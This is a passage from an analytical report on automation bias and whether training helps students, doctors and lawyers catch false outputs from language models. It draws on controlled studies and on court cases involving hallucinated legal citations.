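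These results appear to conflict with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that Manzey co-wrote, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since some of Reichenbach and colleagues' students still followed the wrong diagnosis after encountering an earlier wrong one. The experiment suggests that experiencing a failure can make automation bias less common than a warning alone does, at least among paid volunteers.

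### Four rounds of judging AI drafts

The Berlin aid gave short diagnoses, whereas a language model's errors may be hidden in long, polished text. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) tested practice on such texts with 744 Chinese undergraduates. Over four weeks, the students produced four reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words as graded coursework. The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of four ways of working, three of which used the language model Qwen 3.0.

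At the end, all the students looked, without using AI, for 12 seeded errors in a 1,200-word report that a model had written. Four errors were invented or misreported citations, four were logical fallacies, and four were conclusions that the evidence did not support. Students received credit for an error only if they explained what was wrong.

| How students worked on the four reports | Seeded errors caught |
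|---|---|
| The model wrote a draft, and the student judged and revised it | 61.2% |
| The student wrote a draft, then revised it using the model's comments | 52.5% |
| The student wrote a draft, then accepted or rejected the model's changes | 50.8% |
| The student worked without AI | 51.1% |

Students who had judged whole drafts caught about 1.2 more of the 12 errors than those who had worked without AI. The analysis adjusted for how many correct passages each student marked as wrong, so greater suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the advantage, which appeared for all three types of error.

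No group had lessons on how language models fail, so the gain came from practice. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that practice works better than explanation.

Students who accepted or rejected the model's changes had also judged its work in every round, yet they were no better at finding errors than students who had never used it. Fan and Chang suggest that the useful part of the practice may be searching for errors without help. Students who reviewed changes didn't have to search, because the model had already picked out the passages. They also had less AI-written text to judge, which could explain the result just as well. Either way, an employer can't assume that staff who approve a chatbot's edits every day are learning to spot its mistakes.

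The test came immediately after the final round, so it didn't measure whether the improvement lasts. About 14% of the students dropped out, at similar rates in all four groups. The researchers kept no record of which class each student was in, and similarities between classmates could make the results look more certain than they are.

Fan and Chang also found that requiring people to judge a draft doesn't ensure that they judge it themselves. On average, 28% of the prompts from students assigned to judge drafts asked the model to make or replace a judgement, for example by asking what was wrong with a paragraph. Students who had said beforehand that they tended to leave judgement to AI did this more often. Across all four groups, students who reported this tendency caught fewer seeded errors. An employer that made such an exercise compulsory might therefore need to block access to chatbots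 while staff complete it. However, Fan and Chang did not compare required practice with optional practice.

### Exercises in medical schools

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then practised by ranking possible diagnoses for a case, consulting a chatbot and ranking them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. The weakest students gained the most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to improve.

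Students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy worsened both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that it had influenced them, but not whether it had helped. The lecture didn't protect everyone, and without an untrained comparison group, nobody can tell whether it protected anyone. The results also cover only how students used the chatbot during the exercise, so they don't show whether students became better at using it afterwards. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such practice with a teacher-led discussion, which could show students which of their changes were mistakes.

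First-year students at the University of Virginia practised verification more directly. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine*, Worden, Cruise and colleagues (2025) gave each of 155 students a ChatGPT answer about a patient with a suspected genetic disease. The students had two weeks to write a 300- to 500-word critique citing four or five sources from the medical literature. A librarian then gave each student feedback on their sources.

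Unlike the French workshop, the exercise made students consult sources other than the model. But the teachers did not give students the correct answers, so a student who missed an error might not have found out until a later course covered the disease. The researchers also did not measure whether students became better at catching errors.

### Does the improvement last, and does it carry over?

None of these studies tested people weeks or months after the practice. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, and the Berlin psychologists tested people in the same session. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) gives some evidence that a different skill, working out which player in a game is an AI, can last from one session to another. Pupils' odds of voting correctly were about 50% higher on a second day, but they were playing the same game, so this doesn't show that the skill would transfer to a new task.

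*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) summarises general research on learning, which found that people remember more when they recall material than when they reread it, and when they spread practice over time. This is a reason to replace one long session with several short exercises, although the research did not concern false outputs. The research also found that practice can help with a new task that uses the same principle.

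The benefit of practice can be narrow. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an experiment in which some learners corrected their own mistakes with a chatbot tutor's guidance, while others only received explanations. The first group scored 9 percentage points higher on new questions about the skills they had practised (p = 0.048), but had no advantage on questions that went beyond those skills. If checking AI outputs works the same way, someone who has practised finding invented citations may check the citations in a new report but overlook a faulty calculation.

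The French pupils' results are some evidence of broader transfer, because their workshop used examples from outside the science topics in the test. The habit of asking another question seems to have carried over best. That habit is useful in any subject, but pupils still need subject knowledge or a reliable source to tell whether the second answer is right.

### What should a practice exercise contain?

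Learners need to find out which judgements they got wrong. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested whether feedback improves a related skill, telling AI-written texts from human-written ones. People who received immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for those who received none. Participants had to say which text was AI-generated and which was human-written, so becoming more suspicious of every text would not have improved their scores. Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, presumably because they never discovered that their method was failing.

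Feedback should also cover right answers that learners reject. None of these studies tested such feedback separately, but the programmers in the study by Leffrang and colleagues relied less on good advice after seeing bad advice. An exercise that pointed out only missed errors could likewise teach people to reject more answers, including correct ones.

An exercise therefore has to include right outputs as well as wrong ones, but the best proportion is unknown. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, surveyed final-year medical students using ten chatbot answers to clinical scenarios, five of them wrong. A set like this would provide a lot of practice quickly, but it could teach learners to expect far more errors than they will see at work. A course could begin with many errors and gradually make them rarer. This approach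 is untested, but Reichenbach and colleagues' results show that even one failure can affect how people check outputs for the rest of a session.

The errors used in practice should also not follow a misleading pattern. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom system in which pupils write instructions for a chatbot. If the instructions are unclear, the system rewrites the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong, and it stops once the instructions improve. This exposes pupils to convincing false outputs, but it might also lead them to conclude that clear instructions guarantee true answers. Placing some errors in replies to clear instructions would avoid this. The Berlin results also support including every kind of error that matters in the learner's job, omissions as well as false statements.

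The case for practising in the learner's own field rests mainly on reasoning, since none of these studies compared it with practice in another field. The Berlin participants had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only those who had passed a test. These participants therefore knew enough to recognise a wrong diagnosis, while many of the Estonian pupils lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer to their puzzles. A payroll clerk who practises on payroll calculations already knows what a correct one looks like and which records to check it against.

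## Do trained doctors still accept wrong diagnoses from a model?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. Such doctors should be hard to mislead, because they know medicine and something about the tool. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and NEJM AI published it in 2026.

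All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, many times more than the hour's talk that could probably satisfy the European Commission. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. According to the trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), doctors could join only if their training had included hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content. Neither description mentions practice on deliberately planted errors with feedback, so the doctors may never have found out which errors they tended to miss.

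The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references, but didn't have to. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive the recommendations unaltered and the other half to receive a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. LUMS describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. In a made-up example, the advice might suggest a heart attack when the patient's tearing back pain and unequal blood pressure in the two arms point to a torn aorta.

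For each case, doctors listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their first choice and what they would do next. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice a doctor had received.

| | Unaltered advice (22 doctors) | Errors in three cases (22 doctors) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
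| First-choice diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

LUMS registered a marking scale that gives half marks for a reasonable alternative diagnosis, so the second row doesn't strictly show the share of correct diagnoses. But hardly anyone seems to have earned half marks, because the published standard deviations (28.9 and 42.5 points) are almost as large as all-or-nothing marking would produce (29.3 and 42.6). The first-choice diagnosis was therefore wrong in about one case in ten with unaltered advice and about one in four when half of the advice was flawed.

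### How much harm did the flawed advice do?

These averages understate the harm in the flawed cases, because they cover all six cases and the advice differed in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted drop in reasoning scores in the flawed cases was about 28 points, compared with 14 across all six. On the same assumption, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 62% in the flawed cases, both for reasoning and for their first-choice diagnosis. They still usually reached the right diagnosis, but far less often than the other group.

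About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. If the errors affected only these participants, the drop among them was about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7) in the flawed cases.

The errors may also have affected the other three cases. A doctor who noticed a mistake in one recommendation may have distrusted a good one in the next, as the programmers in the study by Leffrang and colleagues did. If so, part of the drop was due to under-reliance on good recommendations.

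A more serious difficulty is that the comparison group received good advice rather than none. Suppose a doctor would score 60% alone and 85% with good advice. If that doctor receives bad advice, ignores it and scores 60%, the result is 25 points below the comparison group even though the bad advice misled nobody. Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but it may reflect both the harm of following bad advice and the loss of good advice. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects, as would a count of how often doctors chose the wrong diagnosis that the researchers had inserted.

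The errors still likely misled some doctors, since most of them consulted the advice and the drop was large. The rate in a clinic could differ, because a model in use would probably not be wrong in half of its cases.

### When the model's advice was mostly good

The same group had already tested whether trained doctors benefit from a model's help. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan completed a trial that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. They had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Doctors in both arms spent about the same time on each case.

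The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so those doctors must have missed some of its good advice, perhaps by rejecting it, asking the wrong questions or copying only part of an answer. But LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. Some doctors may well have caught the model's errors in these cases, although they could also have scored higher by chance or by writing a fuller answer.

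A gain like this is poor evidence that doctors are detecting errors. When a model does better than the doctors using it, a doctor can score higher by trusting it more. A course that made doctors less critical of the model's advice could look successful in this trial but do harm in the later one, where half of the advice given to one group was wrong.

### Why neither trial shows what the training did

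Every doctor in both trials had completed AI training, so neither trial can show how they would have done without it. The earlier trial measured the effect of access to the model by comparing doctors who had it with doctors who didn't. The later one compared doctors who received good advice with doctors who received some bad advice, to measure the effect of the errors.

The earlier paper nevertheless says that its results underscore the "critical need for AI education". The results are compatible with that claim, but also with the course being useless and the model being helpful.

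In the later trial, trained doctors scored 14 points lower with flawed advice, so the course did not fully protect them. It may still have made them less vulnerable, but that depends on how many points they would have lost without training. If they would have lost 25, the course prevented nearly half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only 5, it made them more vulnerable.

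In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also notes that this trial had no untrained group for comparison. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and describes the trial as the only randomised one that bears on whether training protects doctors from a model's errors. The search could have missed others, since Sánchez chose the studies alone and did not accept preprints as evidence. The recent study of medical students by Hayden and colleagues also had no untrained group.

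To isolate the effect of training, a trial also has to give the untrained group the same tool. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* (2025), one group of doctors got five minutes of training in ChatGPT and then answered questions with its help. The other group got five minutes of training in searching the medical literature and used ordinary internet searches. Any difference between the groups could come from the ChatGPT training or from ChatGPT itself.

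The missing experiment would give clean advice to some doctors and flawed advice to others, in both a trained and an untrained group. It would also have to be fairly large. The drop in the Lahore trial has a margin of error of about 5.7 points either way. If researchers added 44 untrained doctors and measured their drop equally precisely, the difference between the two drops would have a margin of about 5.7 × √2, or 8 points. The experiment would probably not detect the benefit of a course that reduced the drop from 14 points to 10.

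Even that experiment would not show the effect of making the course compulsory, because the doctors in it would be volunteers, like those in the Lahore trials.

### Can American doctors serve as the untrained group?

An earlier American trial looks like a substitute for the missing group. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six cases and randomly gave half the doctors access to GPT-4, without training in prompting. Access barely changed the doctors' scores (adjusted difference 2 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8), although GPT-4 did very well alone.

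| | United States, 2023 | Pakistan, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | None from the researchers | 20 hours for both groups |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time allowed | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Model alone | 92% (median) | 11.5 points above doctors using it |

The difference between the American gain of 2 points and the Pakistani gain of 27.5 can't simply be credited to training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) comes close to making that inference. After describing the American result, it cites other recent work suggesting stronger benefits when doctors get AI-literacy training along with a model's support. Goh and colleagues themselves proposed that training in prompting might help.

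The difference in starting scores alone undermines the subtraction. An American doctor who started at the typical score of 74% could gain at most 26 points, which is less than the Pakistani doctors gained. Comparing only the final scores would lead to the opposite conclusion, because the untrained Americans with a model scored higher (76%) than the trained Pakistanis with one (71.4%). Neither comparison isolates the effect of training, because the doctors, their usual references, the model and the time limit also differed.

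Of the 50 American doctors, 21 used language models more than once a month. Regular use isn't the same as training, but some of the doctors may have taken a course elsewhere. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 5 points among the more regular users and lowered them by half a point among the others, but the confidence intervals were far too wide to show a difference between the groups.

Even without these differences, the American trial would provide little evidence about false outputs, because Goh and colleagues planted no errors in GPT-4's answers. A doctor who copied every answer would have scored well. The doctors' main problem was probably failing to benefit from good advice.

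### Does clinical experience protect doctors?

Medical expertise might protect doctors even if AI training does not, since a doctor who knows the right diagnosis can see that the model's is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, before language models were common in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

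| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still in fewer than half of the cases. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that it was surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected.

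The radiologists did not also read the mammograms without suggestions, a gap the later Lahore trial shares. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), a smaller study, did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, and in some scans the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both with and without AI.

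Both studies found that inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead, but their results differ on whether long experience can protect someone completely. The second study had so few readers that its result for the most experienced could easily be due to chance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also found that more advanced radiology training had a strong protective effect, but it included only 20 residents (doctors training in a specialty). Researchers can't assign experience at random, so the senior doctors in all three studies may have differed in other ways, such as how readily they disagree with advice.

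Professional skill seems to offer less protection when the AI overlooks something. Sánchez describes a 2026 study of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast-screening programme. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These were omission errors, in the Berlin psychologists' terms. A radiologist who knows what a tumour looks like may still not look in the right place when the AI has marked nothing there.

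Doctors can also give up a correct answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer multiple-choice questions alone. The physicians then saw a model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. The model made its errors without the researchers planting them. Seeing the model's answers raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer.

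The study also recorded what happened when the physician was wrong and the model right, so we can estimate discrimination (d′) and the response threshold (c) for disagreements between the two. Chanda and colleagues did not report these values, but their counts give the following estimates.

| Physician's view of the sources | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
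| At least one supports the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 of 121 (23%) | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| None supports the answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | 0.99 | −0.91 |
| All these disagreements | 31 of 48 (65%) | 61 of 171 (36%) | 0.74 | 0.00 |

Physicians who thought a source supported the model's answer had to be much more suspicious of the answer before they rejected it. They may also have been worse at telling wrong advice from right, though the numbers are small. Even specialists who looked at the sources could therefore miss errors. The sources may not have caused all the difference, because physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Some of the correct answers that physicians gave up may also have been lucky guesses, and it is reasonable to doubt a guess when a usually reliable model disagrees.

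These physicians had the advantage of committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Doctors in the Lahore trials, by contrast, could consult the model whenever they liked. The same research group has since tested on-screen cues as a safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

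## What happens in workplaces and courts where training is required?

When a doctor follows a chatbot's wrong advice, outsiders seldom hear about it. Lawyers' mistakes with AI are easier to study, because anyone can look up a citation and courts often publish what they find. Some of the law firms where lawyers made these mistakes already had AI policies, and at least one had made training compulsory.

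### What the case database includes

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. Most involve fake citations. He leaves out mere accusations, except for some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, and he doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

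The list had 1,434 cases in mid-May 2026, according to Blanchard and colleagues. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the blog of the AI vendor Vaquill. The list therefore grew by about five cases a day. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the list isn't definitive because it relies partly on contributions from readers.

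Most of these cases are not evidence about staff training, because the people involved had no employer to train them. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that 60% of the American cases analyzed by the website LawDistrict involved people representing themselves. The British barrister Matthew Lee counts at least 38 UK decisions in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, and traced 21 of them to people without a lawyer and 10 to lawyers.

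LawDistrict also sorted 3,609 individual errors by type. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescribed real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A lawyer who only confirmed that each cited case existed could therefore have missed nearly half the errors.

### Compulsory modules at Sullivan & Cromwell

The clearest example of mandatory training comes from the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. On 9 April 2026, its lawyers filed an emergency motion containing false citations in a bankruptcy case. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge in a letter (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026). He co-chairs the firm's restructuring practice (Bloomberg Law, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations*, 2026).

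Dietderich said that the firm's lawyers can use generative AI tools only after completing two training modules, and that the firm tracks and verifies completion. The modules include repeated warnings about invented cases, misinterpreted authorities and inaccurate quotations, and cover the consequences other lawyers have faced for such errors. In them, the firm tells lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" and makes clear that failing to verify a model's output independently violates firm policy. The duty to check is also in the office manual.

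The people who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's ordinary citation review then missed the errors. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed them out.

The letter corrects 21 passages of the motion. One correction changed the volume and year cited for a decision and the words quoted from it. Dietderich attributed some of the motion's errors to AI and others at least partly to people, but did not say which were which. The firm also found mistakes in other documents in the same case, such as wrong cross-references, which it did not believe came from AI. Its review process therefore seems to have been missing ordinary human errors too, and more training on hallucinations would not fix that.

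The modules covered two of the four steps to catching an error by teaching lawyers to suspect a model's output and telling them to check it, but someone still didn't check. Dietderich did not identify who drafted the motion or which tool they used. The drafter had probably completed the modules, but this isn't certain, because a person can use a public chatbot without the firm's permission. One failure also doesn't show that the modules were useless, because they may have led other lawyers to catch errors that nobody outside the firm heard about.

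At the time of the letter, the firm had rechecked everything it had filed in the case and was considering whether to strengthen its training and review.

### Firms with a policy but no proof of training

Other firms had told their lawyers to verify AI output but could not show that a particular lawyer had understood the instruction. Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, a large American firm, distributed an AI policy in June 2023 that required users to verify AI-prepared material before it left the firm. In July and August 2025, Cassie Preston, a lawyer in the firm's Atlanta office, filed three documents that cited invented or misused authorities in an Alabama hospital's bankruptcy case. Gordon Rees (2025) argued in its response to the court that she would have avoided the problem if she had followed the policy.

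However, the firm had no record that Preston had acknowledged the policy, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025). She had read the firm's handbook when she joined but did not remember everything in it. The judge could not tell whether she knew that language models invent legal authorities. The case is therefore evidence that distributing a policy may not be enough, but it does not show that a training course failed.

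Preston told the court that she normally checked citations in Westlaw, a legal database, but had not done so for the first of the three documents. She had little experience of bankruptcy law and too little time to learn it. After denying that anyone had used AI, she admitted knowing that someone else had used it to prepare the document. A firm that trains only the users of its AI tools could miss a lawyer who, like Preston, signs text that another person generated.

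On 21 August, opposing lawyers also gave her a more specific warning than any course could, by filing lists of the faulty citations in her first document. Five days later, she filed the other two documents, which contained more errors. One was an invented quotation that had appeared in the first document and was now attributed to a different case.

The firm learned of the problem at the end of August. It paid $55,721 in legal fees to the other side and searched about 2,700 of Preston's documents for court filings to check. In September it adopted a rule requiring every lawyer to check all the citations in a document before filing it, or confirm that a colleague on the case had done so. In October it held training for its partners, which included an outside speaker and used this case as a cautionary example. Because the rule and the training came within about a month of each other, nobody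 could attribute any later fall in errors to one rather than the other.

The judge reprimanded Preston and imposed no further sanctions on the firm, on certain conditions. The firm had to give its lawyers the court's opinion and its updated policies, and verify that they had received them, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm faced a new accusation a few months later. The accusation alone does not establish an error, and even a proven error in one brief would not show that the new measures had no effect across a large firm.

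Gordon Rees's response also describes *Johnson v. Dunn*, a July 2025 decision about another firm, whose AI policy dated from 2023. Its lawyers broke the policy by filing two motions with five citations invented by ChatGPT. After the false citations were discovered, the firm planned more training and began requiring a review of every legal authority before filing. Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded the lawyers and removed them from the case, but released the firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct and responded seriously to it.

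Gordon Rees cited this decision because it hoped for the same leniency. Both judges gave the firms credit for their efforts, so firms have a reason to have a policy and a training course even if neither helps anyone catch an error.

### What the English High Court expects

English judges have asked for more than published rules. The leading decision, the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), concerned two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases in separate proceedings. Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson decided against contempt proceedings, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025).

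The judges noted that regulators had already issued guidance on AI but held that doing so "on its own is insufficient", according to Kingsley Napley, a law firm that acted for a law centre involved in one of the cases. They invited the professional bodies for solicitors and barristers to consider urgently what else to do. They also required people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands and complies with their duties when using AI. In future cases of this kind, the court expects to ask whether leaders have done so.

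According to CMS, a lawyer's duty to check also covers work by trainees and paralegals. A lawyer in England who, like Preston, signed a document that someone else had written with AI would therefore still have to verify it.

The two cases support the judges' view of guidance, since lawyers cited fake cases despite it, but they don't show that training would work better. Andrew Edge (2025), writing for the barristers' chambers 11KBW, expects courts to be less forgiving of firms that have not provided adequate guidance and training. This is his reading of the judgment, and a firm that follows it might offer a course and do nothing more. The judges' word "effective" suggests a stricter test than Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which now calls only for measures that support AI literacy. But it is much easier for a managing partner to document attendance than to show that a course has reduced errors.

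Courts can also require filers to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one American state's court rules, under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This duty applies to every filing, whatever the filer has learned about AI. How people check also matters. The library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Those tools may have improved since, but lawyers can avoid relying on them by opening the cited decision.

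### Courses that judges order

Some judges order lawyers to take AI training as part of a sanction. In May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, The Straits Times reports. The judge had found that seven quotations in the lawyer's motion were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. Claude had written the first draft, in which a law clerk caught other invented quotations. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it.

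In another case, a lawyer with 40 years of experience cited fake cases from Microsoft's Copilot. He was "shocked" to learn that AI can invent information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI*. The court ordered him to take further legal education, including training in AI ethics.

Even a basic explanation would have taught the second lawyer something new. The Louisiana lawyer already knew that the model had invented quotations, but he needed to learn that asking it to correct itself was not a way to verify them. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, made a similar mistake in 2023. Charlotin reports that when the court and their opponents questioned the decisions they had cited, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written.

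A low rate of repeat offences among lawyers sent on courses would not show that the courses worked. These lawyers have also been fined or publicly rebuked, which gives them another reason to check AI output. Many would probably not be caught a second time even if they reoffended. To isolate the effect of the training, courts would have to order it for a randomly chosen half of the lawyers they sanction and then check a sample of later filings from both groups.

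### Evidence from other workplaces

No field study seems to measure how well employees catch false outputs before and after compulsory training. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies of how people respond to hallucinations are rare, and none of the 18 studies they tabulate follows staff through a required course. The Boston Consulting Group experiment comes closest, but its consultants were volunteers advising a fictional company.

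Public incidents reveal little about whether training helps, because reports often leave out what training the people involved had. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes two incidents inside American courts. In October 2026, an appeals court removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case over an order that a law clerk had prepared with AI. The order cited a decision that doesn't exist, contained invented extracts of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. A state judge in Oklahoma admitted using ChatGPT for research on an order that cited two non-existent cases. Dechert gives no information about training, so neither incident is evidence for or against it. They do show that people who routinely work with legal citations can miss false outputs.

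An employer could run the missing study when it introduces a compulsory course. Suppose a company with 20 offices requires the course in five more randomly chosen offices each quarter. It could then compare offices that have had the course with those still waiting. Better models and heavier use of AI would affect both groups, so they would not distort the comparison much. If some waiting offices could take the same course voluntarily, the company could also estimate the effect of requiring it.

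To find out whether employees catch the model's errors, a company would have to keep the model's original drafts, because a correct final report may mean either that the employee caught an error or that the model didn't make one. Alternatively, the company could plant errors in some drafts, much as employers test staff with fake phishing emails, but it would then need a second reviewer to remove any that staff missed.

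The study would have to be large if errors are rare. If 2% of finished documents contained a false output without the course and 1% with it, the company would need about 2,300 documents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if error rates varied between offices. Planting errors would reduce the number required, because every document with a planted error tests whether someone catches it.

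### Why case counts can't show whether training works

Blanchard and colleagues take the continued flow of legal cases as a sign that awareness, policies and general warnings may be insufficient when people can easily skip verification. Sullivan & Cromwell's experience fits this view. The number of cases is much weaker evidence, because it depends on several things that training doesn't change:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with a false output × share of those that the author misses × share of the missed ones that a court records

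Training in detection is meant to reduce the third factor. In the following made-up example, it succeeds and the number of cases still rises.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Filings with a false output | 10,000 (10%) | 30,000 (10%) |
| False outputs that the author misses | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (5%) |
| Cases that courts record | 500 (50%) | 750 (50%) |

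If people preparing court filings missed half as large a share of AI errors as before, but three times as many filings involved AI, recorded cases of such errors would rise by 50%. If models made fewer errors, recorded cases could fall even though nobody had become better at catching them.

Charlotin's database had 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, compared with 526 from all of 2025, according to Legal Reader. More people are using AI, but courts and opponents may also have become better at noticing its errors. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and the publicity around his database probably brings him cases he would otherwise have missed. Nobody knows how much of the increase comes from each cause.

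When a lawyer finds an invented case and deletes it before filing, there is no public record that the training helped, but a case the lawyer misses may end up in a published judgment. If enough lawyers took the training, the list of those who had still filed false citations would grow even if the training were very good.

Charlotin doesn't systematically record whether the lawyers in the database had taken a course. Even if he did, we couldn't tell whether training helps without knowing what percentage of all lawyers who use AI have taken one, and that percentage is unknown. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 lawyers in the database had taken a course. If 60% of all lawyers who use AI have taken one, trained lawyers end up in the database about 0.3 times as often as untrained ones, which looks like a large benefit. If only 20% have, trained lawyers end up there about 1.7 times as often, which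 looks like harm.

Even with that percentage, the comparison could mislead. Firms that can afford compulsory training may also face opponents who can afford to check every citation, so their errors would be more likely to be found. A firm apologising to a judge also has good reason to mention its training, while a lawyer who never had any may not bring it up.

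## Why do people who know about errors still miss them?

Sullivan & Cromwell repeatedly warned lawyers about invented cases in its training modules, but most people on a compulsory course would already know that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that 82% had heard of hallucinations.

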